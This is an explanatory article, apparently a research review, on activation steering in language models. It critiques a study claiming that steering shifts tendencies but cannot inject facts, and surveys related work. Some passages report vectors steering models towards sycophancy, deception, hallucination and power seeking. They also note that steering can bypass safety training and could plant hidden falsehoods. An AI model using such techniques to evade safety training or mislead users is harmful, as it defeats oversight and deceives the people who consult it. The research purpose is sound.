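# Can activation steering add knowledge to a language model, or only strengthen tendencies it already has?

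## What is activation steering, and what would it mean for it to add knowledge?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same. Usually, an engineer adds one list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state partway through its processing. This can make the text warmer, more cautious, more flattering, or preoccupied with weddings. Researchers use steering to study how models represent concepts and to control models with little computation, but they disagree about how much it can change. A vector can clearly change how a model responds, for example by making it flatter its users, but it is much less clear whether a vector can also change what the model knows.

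### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Nearly all current models do this with an architecture called the transformer.

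*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer processes text between its first and last layers. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and an addition persists unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Some components, the attention heads, also move information from one token's stream to another's, so a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up information about a name near its start.

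Steering is possible because the layers pass information to each other by adding vectors to the stream. An engineer can add a vector too, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

### The operation

The numbers in the stream at a given moment are the model's activations. Write h for the activations at one layer and one token position. Steering replaces them with

h′ = h + αv

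where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is the number that multiplies it. The later layers receive h′ and carry on as usual.

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, the first for how much the text is about food and the second for how inclined the model is to agree with the user. A user proposes eating nothing but dessert, and at the chosen layer h = (4, −1), which represents food and mild disagreement. Let v = (0.5, 2). With α = 1, the model continues from (4.5, 1) and now leans towards agreeing. With α = −1, it continues from (3.5, −3) and disagrees more strongly. With α = 10, it continues from (9, 19). The later layers may never have received values like these in training, so the output is likely to become incoherent.

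The starting activation matters too. If the user had proposed something dreadful, so that h = (4, −6), the same vector at α = 1 would give (4.5, −4), which still represents disagreement. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the general point that an engineer can reuse a fixed vector in any context, but its effect depends on the activations it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the sum.

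The coordinates in a real model don't have such clear labels. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the activation space, each spread over many coordinates. According to *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), this only needs to hold approximately. The paper also warns that models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so pushing along one can disturb others. This happens in the example, where the 0.5 means that a push towards agreement also makes the text slightly more about food.

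### Where the vector comes from

The most common method is to compare the model's activations on examples of a behaviour with those on counterexamples. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this with a single pair of prompts and named the method Activation Addition. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then scaled the resulting vector and added it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. The model had completed a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it produced a declaration of love. Another vector, made from "weddings" minus a blank space, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer of GPT-2-XL,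 a model from 2019.

One pair makes a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead:

1. Take a question with two answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour. An item for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.
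2. Make two copies. End one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer.
3. Run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at the answer letter, at one layer.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.

With a⁺ and a⁻ for the two recordings and n for the number of pairs, the mean-difference vector is

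v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

If three pairs in the two-dimensional example gave differences of (1, 2), (0, 3) and (0.5, 1), their average would be (0.5, 2), the vector used above. Both copies in a pair contain the same question, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the question's contribution. Averaging also removes the difference between the letters A and B, provided the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A about as often as B.

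Panickssery and colleagues then added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. On the same test, the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it. The sycophancy vector worked better in free text. When given the dessert proposal, which is one of their prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model called it a great idea at a strength of 2 and declined to recommend it at −2. Larger strengths degraded the writing.

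A trained vector is optimized for its effect on the model's output, while a mean-difference vector is calculated from how the model's internal states differ when it reads two sets of examples. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze the weights of a small GPT-2 model and searched for the vector that made a chosen sentence most probable. They started with random numbers and used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction reduces an error. Adding a single vector in the middle layers was enough for the model to reproduce the sentence almost word for word. The model reproduced random strings of tokens less well, so the method relied partly on the model's existing knowledge of English.

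Training reduces an error L, whose gradient g at the steered layer is the direction in which a small change to the stream would raise L fastest. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that when α is fixed, the gradient for the steering vector v is αg. Each training step moves v against this gradient, so the training examples influence v, and they may contain information that is new to the model. A failure with mean-difference vectors therefore does not show that every steering vector would fail.

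### Constant, position-specific and input-dependent steering

Methods also differ in where and when they add the vector. Constant steering adds the same vector regardless of the input. For example, Contrastive Activation Addition adds it at every token of the answer.

Position-specific steering adds a vector only at chosen tokens. Activation Addition did this at the start of the prompt, but an engineer can also choose the tokens of a name. Attention heads can then carry the change to later positions that refer to that name, so the change might stay attached to one person instead of affecting the whole answer. Researchers use the term "binding" for the link between an attribute and the thing that has it. A fact nearly always needs binding because it is about something in particular, while a cheerful tone does not.

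Input-dependent steering computes the intervention from the current activations. The simplest version puts a gate in front of the vector,

h′ = h + α g(h) v

where g(h) lies between 0 and 1. *GAPS* (2026) describes one such method, CAST, in which the gate opens only when the activations align closely enough with a direction that marks some condition. GAPS itself gates each coordinate separately. *IDEEA* (2026) varies the direction: it sorts example activations into clusters, keeps a vector for each, and can add the one belonging to the cluster nearest the current activation. *Where to Steer* (2026) lets the input decide which layer receives the vector.

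With these refinements, the more computation an intervention does, the harder it becomes to tell whether a fact in the output came from the model or from the intervention. For example, a gate that recognised a thousand questions and added a different vector for each would amount to a lookup table attached to the model.

### Steering beside prompting and fine-tuning

Ostermann and colleagues compare ways of adapting a model by picturing it moving through a landscape. Fine-tuning (further training of the weights) reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Removing the steering vector restores the original model exactly. Steering also takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector, compared with ten minutes on two to fine-tune on 1,000 examples. Steering can also add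 to the effect of the other methods. Instructions in the system prompt alone raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and instructions plus the vector raised it to 0.93.

Prompting and steering are more alike than they look, because a prompt can influence later tokens only through the activations it produces. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering and tries to imitate it. Popular steering methods imitated prompts poorly. Steering with a separate strength for each token, estimated from the activations, came closer, but prompting still did better on IFEval, a benchmark of compliance with detailed instructions. Activations can carry new facts, since a prompt that states a new fact gets it into the activations. It remains an open question whether adding a vector can also supply a new fact.

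### Three meanings of "adding knowledge"

Elicitation means bringing out knowledge or skill that a model has but does not show by default. For example, a model might name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but switch to Sydney when a user insists on it. Adding a vector that reduces sycophancy may restore the correct answer, and the vector does not need to contain any information about Australia to do this.

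Recombination means joining concepts the model already has in a way it would not on its own. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Perhaps no prompt would make it write eloquent mathematics, since it never saw any, but steering might activate the eloquence and the mathematics together and so produce something new.

Injection means giving the model information that is in neither its weights nor its prompt. Suppose someone picks a four-digit door code this morning. A model that finished training last year cannot know it. If the steered model reliably gives the right digits when asked for the code, the digits must have come from the steering.

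Telling these apart from the outside is difficult. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical if all anyone measures is what the model does by default. They write about fine-tuning, where the contrast is between eliciting a capability and teaching one, and they propose to measure how much information the training supplied. Their quantity adds up, example by example, how much worse the model predicts each new answer during training than the finished model predicts answers it has not seen:

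EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

When a small amount of added information produces a large improvement, that suggests the model already had the ability. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of a performance gap.

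A steering vector is also small, so when one improves performance across a whole subject, it is more likely to be eliciting knowledge the model already has than adding new knowledge. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single fact, such as a four-digit code, which is about 13 bits. A vector's small size alone is no reason to think it couldn't hold that much.

### The disputed claim

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering on fifty behaviours and concluded that it works primarily as a "dispositional modulator" and not as a "propositional injector". They argue that a vector can shift a disposition (a tendency that shows across many situations, such as flattery or caution), but cannot supply propositions (claims that are true or false, such as "Marie Curie discovered radium") or the substance of a complex role.

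Turner and colleagues doubted in 2023 that activation steering could teach a model a new skill. That doubt remains in the later version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, which withdrew the original's claim to state-of-the-art results. The Curie example shows why the definitions matter. If a model's training data covered Curie, producing that sentence requires eliciting what the model already learned, so a failure would not show that steering can't inject new knowledge.

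Whether steering can add knowledge affects both how developers can use it and how it can be misused. If it only modulates tendencies, a developer can use it to make a model less sycophantic but should not expect it to correct an outdated fact. Steering requires access to a model's activations. Ordinary commercial interfaces did not expose these when Turner and colleagues wrote, but anyone who downloads an open model has access to them. Bas and Novak warn that such a person can bypass safety training with simple arithmetic on the residual stream. Doing so only requires eliciting what the model already has. If steering can only elicit, it cannot supply dangerous knowledge that a developer has kept out of the model. If it can also inject knowledge, someone misusing it would learn nothing from information they had to supply themselves, but they could plant a falsehood in a model that other people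 consult, and neither the weights nor the visible prompt would show it.

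## What did the study behind the claim find?

Bas and Novak steered one language model towards fifty behaviours and compared the results with those from asking for each behaviour in the prompt. Steering did about as well as prompting at giving the model a personality trait, but much worse at making it play a famous scientist. The experiment did not test whether steering can give a model knowledge it lacks.

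Bas and Novak (2025) posted *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* in November 2025 and changed its listed title to *What Can We Actually Steer?* when they revised it in January 2026. The new title contains no claim about facts, and in the abstract they claim only that steering success depends heavily on the type of behaviour. But the body of the revised paper still contains the argument about facts, and its first page still has the old title. Both versions have the same file size, so the revision probably changed little else. The scores below come from the revised version.

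### How the experiment worked

Bas and Novak chose behaviours from five categories and ranked the categories from simple to complex. The simplest are style cues, such as writing in capitals or using double spacing. Next come persona archetypes, such as a pirate, a vegan advocate or an athlete, and then the five standard dimensions of personality, such as extraversion and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood). Fourth is misalignment, which covers sycophancy, deception, manipulation, hallucination (making things up), narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Public figures, such as Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Albert Einstein, rank as the most complex because imitating them means reproducing their manner of speaking, expertise and biography.

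For each behaviour, the researchers wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for something neutral. Pairing each prompt with 20 questions gave 200 examples. They ran these examples through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and recorded the activations at layer 15. They computed a mean-difference vector from these activations and added it at the same layer while the model answered new questions.

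The rival method was a one-sentence prompt that began with "You are", described the persona, and ended with the question. Bas and Novak gave the same template to Llama and to a larger model from OpenAI.

GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, gave each answer three scores from 0 to 100. Trait adherence measures how strongly the answer shows the behaviour, with a separate rubric for each of the fifty behaviours. Coherence measures logic and fluency, and relevance measures whether the answer keeps to the question. GPT-4.1 replied with a single token, and Bas and Novak combined the probabilities it assigned to the possible numbers instead of taking only the most likely one. If this was a weighted average, 60% on 80 and 40% on 90 would give a score of 84. They dropped an answer when less than a quarter of the probability fell on numbers.

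### Steering against prompting

Average trait scores for steering and for prompting Llama were as follows:

| Category | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Results for style cues varied too much to summarise in this way. Steering worked well for double spacing, but was often worse than a prompt at making the model write in capitals.

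The steered scores for misalignment and archetypes are only 4.2 points apart. Misalignment looks like one of the table's two successes, and archetypes like one of its two failures, mainly because prompting did much worse on misalignment. Safety training is a likely reason, since it teaches a model to resist instructions to deceive or manipulate. The comparison therefore depends on both how well prompts work and how well vectors work.

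Scores for individual behaviours changed more than the averages. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting and also did well on power seeking and sycophancy. It lowered the scores for Marie Curie and the doctor, one of several professions in the set, by between 40 and 60 points.

The trait scores also don't measure whether an answer was relevant or coherent, so an anxious answer that ignored the question could still score very high for neuroticism. Over all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. Bas and Novak report that the steered model often lost track of the question, repeated itself or wrote sentences that did not follow from one another.

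The hallucination result is especially hard to interpret because steering can damage the text. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, found that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge may score as hallucination even though the steering has failed. They therefore excluded any setting where four or more of 32 answers were not fluent, and a vector still raised the hallucination score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hallucination does seem easy to steer, but coherence averaged 49.3 in Bas and Novak's study, so some of their 60 points may come from gibberish. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because adding the hallucination vector raised the average score for free text from four models from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 4-point scale, and so did subtracting it.

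### Stronger steering and better vectors

Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. Trait expression rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, a pattern they call an inverted U. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased, approaching zero at the largest strengths.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived such a curve from a simplified language model and found the same pattern in real ones. In their model, steering multiplies each token's probability by

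e^(αM)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here α is the steering strength, and M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier the token is in texts that show the concept than in the texts used for contrast.

Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 90%, "ship" 9% and "arr" 1%, and their values of M are 0, 1 and 2. At a strength of 2, a pirate vector raises "ship" to about 32% and "arr" to 26%, and the output sounds like a pirate. At a strength of 5, "ship" falls to 6% and "arr" rises to 94%, so the model outputs almost nothing else. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining as the strength increases. The strength at which other tokens peak depends on the context, so a setting that suits one question may be too strong for the next.

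Vectors made from more examples could be used at higher strengths. In Bas and Novak's illustration, the vegan persona, vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths. Those from larger sets kept giving better results as the strength rose, and the text collapsed at a higher strength. They suggest that about ten examples are enough to find the direction, and that a hundred or more remove noise from it.

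The researchers also tested whether the separation between the positive and negative examples could predict how well a vector would work. Across the fifty behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the trait score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.756). They take this to mean that a vector's direction matters far more than its length. However, they describe the separation in one place as the difference between the model's activations on the two sets of examples, and in another as the difference between the examples' trait scores. If they used trait scores, the null result is not evidence about the geometry of the activations.

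Distance alone is a weak measure in any case, because it ignores how widely the examples scatter. Hundia and colleagues used a measure that takes account of this, the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions of the positive and negative examples along the steering direction. If the two averages are 10 apart and each set has a standard deviation of 20, then d′ is 0.5 and the sets overlap heavily. If the averages are 4 apart but each standard deviation is 1, then d′ is 4 and the sets barely overlap. Hundia and colleagues steered three models at the layer with the highest d′, using vectors averaged over whole written answers, and typically got 89% of the improvement available at the best layer. Hundia and colleagues compared layers for the same behaviour, whereas Bas and Novak compared behaviours at the same layer, so the results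 do not conflict. They show that a measurement made before steering can be useful, even if raw distance is not.

### The explanation Bas and Novak give

Bas and Novak explain the table by distinguishing "internal traits" from "external knowledge". In their view, traits such as neuroticism are continuous tendencies that change how the model speaks. They think the residual stream probably encodes these as dense directions, which would make it easy for a vector to push the model along one. They describe misalignment behaviours similarly, as "primitive" drives that are easy to amplify.

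The researchers argue that playing Marie Curie relies on sparse pieces of knowledge about her. Adding a Curie vector "does not activate the necessary subgraph of biographical knowledge" unless the context already contains it. Steering can then change the style of an answer, but it cannot produce the substance of a person without making the text less coherent. They argue that the same applies to archetypes, because playing a pirate requires a pirate's vocabulary.

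This is a hypothesis about the model's internals, but the evidence for it comes from scores on the model's output. Bas and Novak did not measure how densely Llama encodes neuroticism or trace which parts of it store facts about Curie. Their sorting of the behaviours is also open to question, since being a vegan advocate looks at least as much like a disposition as a body of knowledge.

### Did the model lack the knowledge?

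The prompting score for public figures is evidence against the idea that the experiment tested knowledge injection. Llama scored 89.1 when Bas and Novak told it whom to play. A short description can hold only a few biographical facts, so most of the content of its answers must have come from the model's weights. The steered model had the same weights, so the vector failed to elicit knowledge the model already had. Bas and Novak's own word "activate" fits this reading, because a vector can only activate knowledge that is already in the model.

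Bas and Novak made their vectors from prompts about familiar types and famous people. They did not try to convey anything missing from Llama's training data, so even a perfect score for Marie Curie would not have shown that steering can add new facts to a model.

The study did not measure factual accuracy either. Its relevance rubric penalises hallucinations, but it combines them with digressions in a single score. Two steered versions of Curie could receive the same trait score if they sounded equally like her, even if one correctly dated the discovery of polonium to 1898 and the other dated it to 1920. A model that got every fact right but talked like an ordinary AI assistant could receive a low score. Asking the steered model twenty biographical questions with known answers would distinguish lost knowledge from a poor imitation, and repeating the questions without the steering vector would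 show whether steering had made recall worse.

### Was the steering too strong, or in the wrong place?

The low coherence suggests a simpler explanation for the public-figure result, namely that the vectors were too strong. In the strength sweep, answers in this category lost quality at relatively low strengths. Bas and Novak do not state which strength or mix of strengths they used for the category averages. If the strength was past the point where the Curie answers became incoherent, those answers would have scored badly whatever the model knew.

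The same steering strength can also shift activations by very different amounts because, as Raj notes, mean-difference vectors vary in length from one behaviour to another. Suppose the activations at a layer typically have a length of 20. At a strength of 3, a vector of length 2 adds a shift of 6, or 30% of the typical activation length, while a vector of length 6 adds 18, or 90%. Raj avoided this by rescaling all vectors at a layer to a common length, but Bas and Novak mention no such step.

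Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, took more precautions than Bas and Novak when they studied 67 behaviours in three models. They normalised every vector and found the range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent for each behaviour. They counted a vector as working only if it moved its own behaviour's score in the intended direction, and 47 to 52 of the 67 passed, depending on the model. If Bas and Novak had compared personality traits and public figures at equal coherence, their scores would be much better evidence of what vectors can express.

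The choice of layer may have favoured traits. Bas and Novak used layer 15 because of earlier work, and they concede that searching several layers might help with the behaviours that failed. Raj searched the layers of Llama 3.1 8B for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and found that the best layers were between 12 and 16. Layer 15 was therefore a sensible choice for such dispositions. None of the seven was a persona or a public figure, so the best layer for Marie Curie could be different. *Where to Steer* searches all layers for each behaviour when it tests the standard method it uses for comparison.

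The results also depend on which tokens the activations come from. Bas and Novak recorded activations at layer 15 as the model processed prompts and questions, but they don't say at which token positions. With Llama 3.1 8B, Hundia and colleagues reached a hallucination score of 0.98 when they averaged activations over all the tokens of an answer, but only 0.39 when they used the last token alone. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that a personality vector based on the average over the input prompt shifted the model's answers reliably, while one taken from the prompt's last token did not.

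Bas and Novak steered only one model, and they acknowledge that larger ones might respond differently to roles that need knowledge. The result for traits may not hold for every model either. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compared two open models and found that one was hard to steer with personality directions that easily steered the other.

Finally, they concede that GPT-4.1, the judge, may score caricatures higher than subtle portrayals because the trait is easier to detect. This could favour steering on personality traits, since an absurdly anxious answer is easy to recognise as anxious. It would help steering less with Marie Curie, who has no comparably obvious manner to exaggerate.

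### Numbers that do not fit together

Some of the paper's results are hard to reconcile. Bas and Novak write that in the strength sweep, archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. Yet in the category averages, personality traits score 90.8 and archetypes 67.1. Using each category's best strength would not explain this gap, because archetypes peaked higher, and averaging over all strengths would not easily explain it, because personality traits also declined sooner. Public figures came last in both results, so that finding is more secure. The claim that steering also fails for archetypes depends only on the category averages.

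The 60-point rise in hallucination is also hard to reconcile with a gain of only 1.9 points for the misalignment category as a whole. If the category contained ten behaviours, hallucination alone would have raised the average by 6 points, so the other nine would have had to fall by about 4.6 points each. That would contradict the conclusion that misalignment behaviours are among the easiest to steer. There would be no conflict if the 60 points were measured against the OpenAI model, but Bas and Novak write only "relative to prompting".

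The study announces a three-way comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning but reports no results for fine-tuning. Those results would have been useful because fine-tuning changes the model without putting a description of the role into the prompt. If a fine-tuned Llama had played Curie well, the problem would be with adding a vector. If it had also failed, the advantage of prompting might come from describing the role in the context. The study also makes a smaller error in giving its total as 2,000 examples, since 200 for each of fifty behaviours makes 10,000.

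The names of the comparison models are also inconsistent. The OpenAI model is GPT-4 in the methods and GPT-4.1 in the results. If it was GPT-4.1, the judge was grading its own answers. The prompted Llama is Llama 3.1 8B in the main text, but an appendix chart's caption lists it as LLaMA-2-70b, an older model with almost nine times as many parameters. If the 89.1 for public figures came from LLaMA-2-70b, the comparison would mix the effect of steering with a difference between models, and the score would no longer show directly what the steered model knew. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B very likely learned who Marie Curie was during training, so failed elicitation remains the likelier explanation.

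## Do other studies find traits easy to steer and knowledge hard?

Other studies also find that steering can shift many personality traits, but that some traits barely move and some vectors shift a trait in the wrong direction. How researchers make the vector often matters at least as much as what they try to steer. These studies rarely compare traits with facts, so they mostly test the first half of Bas and Novak's claim, that dispositions are easy to steer.

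### Persona vectors

Much of the evidence comes from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and demonstrated on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. A persona vector is a kind of mean-difference vector whose contrasting examples are written by the model itself, under instructions to show the trait or avoid it.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applies the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b also scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers call a trait natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. It is intractable if it starts below 70 and gains less than 10, or if the model refuses to write the examples that the method needs.

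| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (such as sarcasm) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Clinician (such as empathy) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| Primary-school teacher (such as patience) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic (such as resourcefulness) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

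The models already showed most of the traits that steering did not increase, so it had little room to add more. Steering added most to exaggerated or unhelpful styles, such as hyperbole, rudeness and hallucination. Any study that reports only the steered score therefore needs careful reading, since a typical assistant is agreeable and conscientious without steering. The researchers also did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, so part of the gain may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

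One failure came from a problem in making the vector. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples when told to be evil, so the researchers made the vector from a publicly available version that someone had fine-tuned to comply. Adding that vector to the original model raised its evil score to about 62 at the best setting. The answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 44), and in some of them the model's reasoning led it back to refusing.

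Two studies of personality found that a trait's expression rises steadily with steering strength. *PERSONA* (2026) reports this for the Big Five, the standard dimensions of personality, and also reports that subtracting a trait's vector suppresses the trait. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports the same rise for three traits, but leaves out any setting that raised perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) by more than 50%. Bas and Novak kept the damaged text in their sweep, which may be why they saw expression fall again at high strengths.

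### Detecting a trait without controlling it

A direction can reveal which trait a model is expressing and still give little control over it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, among them Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. They then recorded its activations as it responded to ordinary questions in character, and fitted a linear regression for each trait:

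s = w · a + b

Here s is a character's score on the trait, a is the activation vector and b is a constant. The fitted w is the direction for that trait. These directions cleanly separated adjectives that go with high scores from those that go with low scores, although the adjectives weren't used in the fitting.

The same directions steered the model only in some settings. The researchers showed the model ten statements, five typical of an extravert and five of an introvert, and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. Adding the extraversion direction moved its choices from the introverted statements to the extraverted ones. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model picked the extraverted statements at every steering strength. Its open-ended answers seemed to change little, although the researchers judged this by reading the answers and did not score them.

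The Big Five traits cannot be inherently hard to steer, because *PERSONA* steered them successfully in written answers, as did Bas and Novak. The regression may be part of the problem, because it finds the direction that best predicts the score, which need not be the direction in which extraverts and introverts differ most. Suppose their activations differ on average by (4, 1). Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 16 because it also reflects many other things, and the second has a variance of 0.25. If the coordinates vary independently within each group, regression divides each difference by its variance, which gives the direction (4/16, 1/0.25), or (0.25, 4). This direction separates the groups well, but adding it hardly changes the first coordinate, where most of the difference lies.

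Mean-difference vectors avoid this problem but can still be unreliable. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) measured how a vector's effect varies from one example to the next. It found that some behaviours were unsteerable and that some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. The variation came from the datasets as well as the models. Vectors also tended to generalise less well when they pushed a model towards something it does not normally do, which is when a developer would most want to use them.

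Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause using 36 datasets on assistant behaviour and personality. Two properties of the training examples predicted how reliably a vector would steer Llama 2 7B Chat. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector v and the activation difference dᵢ for each pair of examples:

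agreement = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ · v) / (|dᵢ| |v|)

The agreement equals 1 when every pair differs in the same direction. Differences of (1, 2), (0, 3) and (0.5, 1) average to a steering vector of (0.5, 2) and have an agreement of 0.97. Differences of (4, 1), (−3, 3) and (0.5, 2) give the same steering vector, but it describes them much less well, and their agreement is only 0.66. Braun's other predictor is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the vector. He concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

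A vector can separate examples of a concept well and still fail to steer a model toward it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, made vectors for individual attention heads in three models. Some detected a concept very well but suppressed it when added. One vector for wealth-seeking had a detection score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, yet pushed the model away from wealth-seeking answers. The researchers searched for such cases, so their examples do not show how common the problem is. But they also devised a test for vectors that steer in the wrong direction, and flipping the sign of those it flagged improved 27 of 30 steering results.

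### What a model says about itself and what it does

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to measure whether steering changed eight styles of thinking and feeling from Jung's theory of personality. Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.6 for "extraverted feeling" without steering, and steering could move the score from 39.7 to 92.4. The score for "extraverted thinking" moved only between 69.8 and 81.5. These scores show how the model describes itself, which may not match how it acts.

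Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the models' behaviour and self-reports. For behaviour, they used two standard psychology tests. In one, the player turns over cards for points at the risk of hitting a losing card, and in the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. For self-reports, they used a general personality questionnaire and another about willingness to take risks.

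They measured each vector's effect by comparing the outcome y when they added the vector with the outcome when they subtracted it, and then dividing by the typical spread for random vectors:

effect = [y(+α) − y(−α)] / SD of the same difference for random vectors

They counted an effect as real if it lay more than 3.5 of these units from the random vectors' average, in the intended direction. The median effects depended heavily on the material behind the vector:

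| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

The vectors made from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report but in none of the 40 tests of behaviour, and stronger steering did not help. Steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker, for example, did not make it take risks.

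The vectors made from instructions seem to be an exception, since they moved both. But an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible also conveys the idea of choosing large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions for such cues from these vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. The vectors made from the model's own choices depended much less on these cues, but they kept only 7% of their effect on the other task, so they seem to encode a policy for one game rather than a general tendency to take risks.

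The researchers also combined a vector that changed the model's behaviour with one that changed how it described itself. Adding the two made the model act more boldly and describe itself as bolder. Reversing the self-description vector made it act more boldly but describe itself as more cautious. Across the four models, such combinations moved behaviour and self-description in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts.

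These results do not fit the word "dispositional" well. A disposition towards risk should show in many situations, including both how a model describes itself and what it chooses. None of the vectors had such a broad effect. Those made from trait descriptions changed how the model described itself but not its decisions, which is almost the reverse of what "dispositional modulator" suggests. The problem is smaller for traits that consist of a way of writing, such as flattery, because a flattering answer shows the trait however the model would describe itself in a questionnaire. The study covers only one trait and examines single decisions, not long tasks in which a model acts repeatedly.

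### Does steering a trait damage the content of answers?

If steering changed only a model's manner, the content of its answers should stay the same. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) tested this with ten short-answer questions from school science and English. They steered three models towards and away from seven traits, including evil, humour and hallucination. GPT-5.2 marked the answers from 0 to 1 using the official rubrics.

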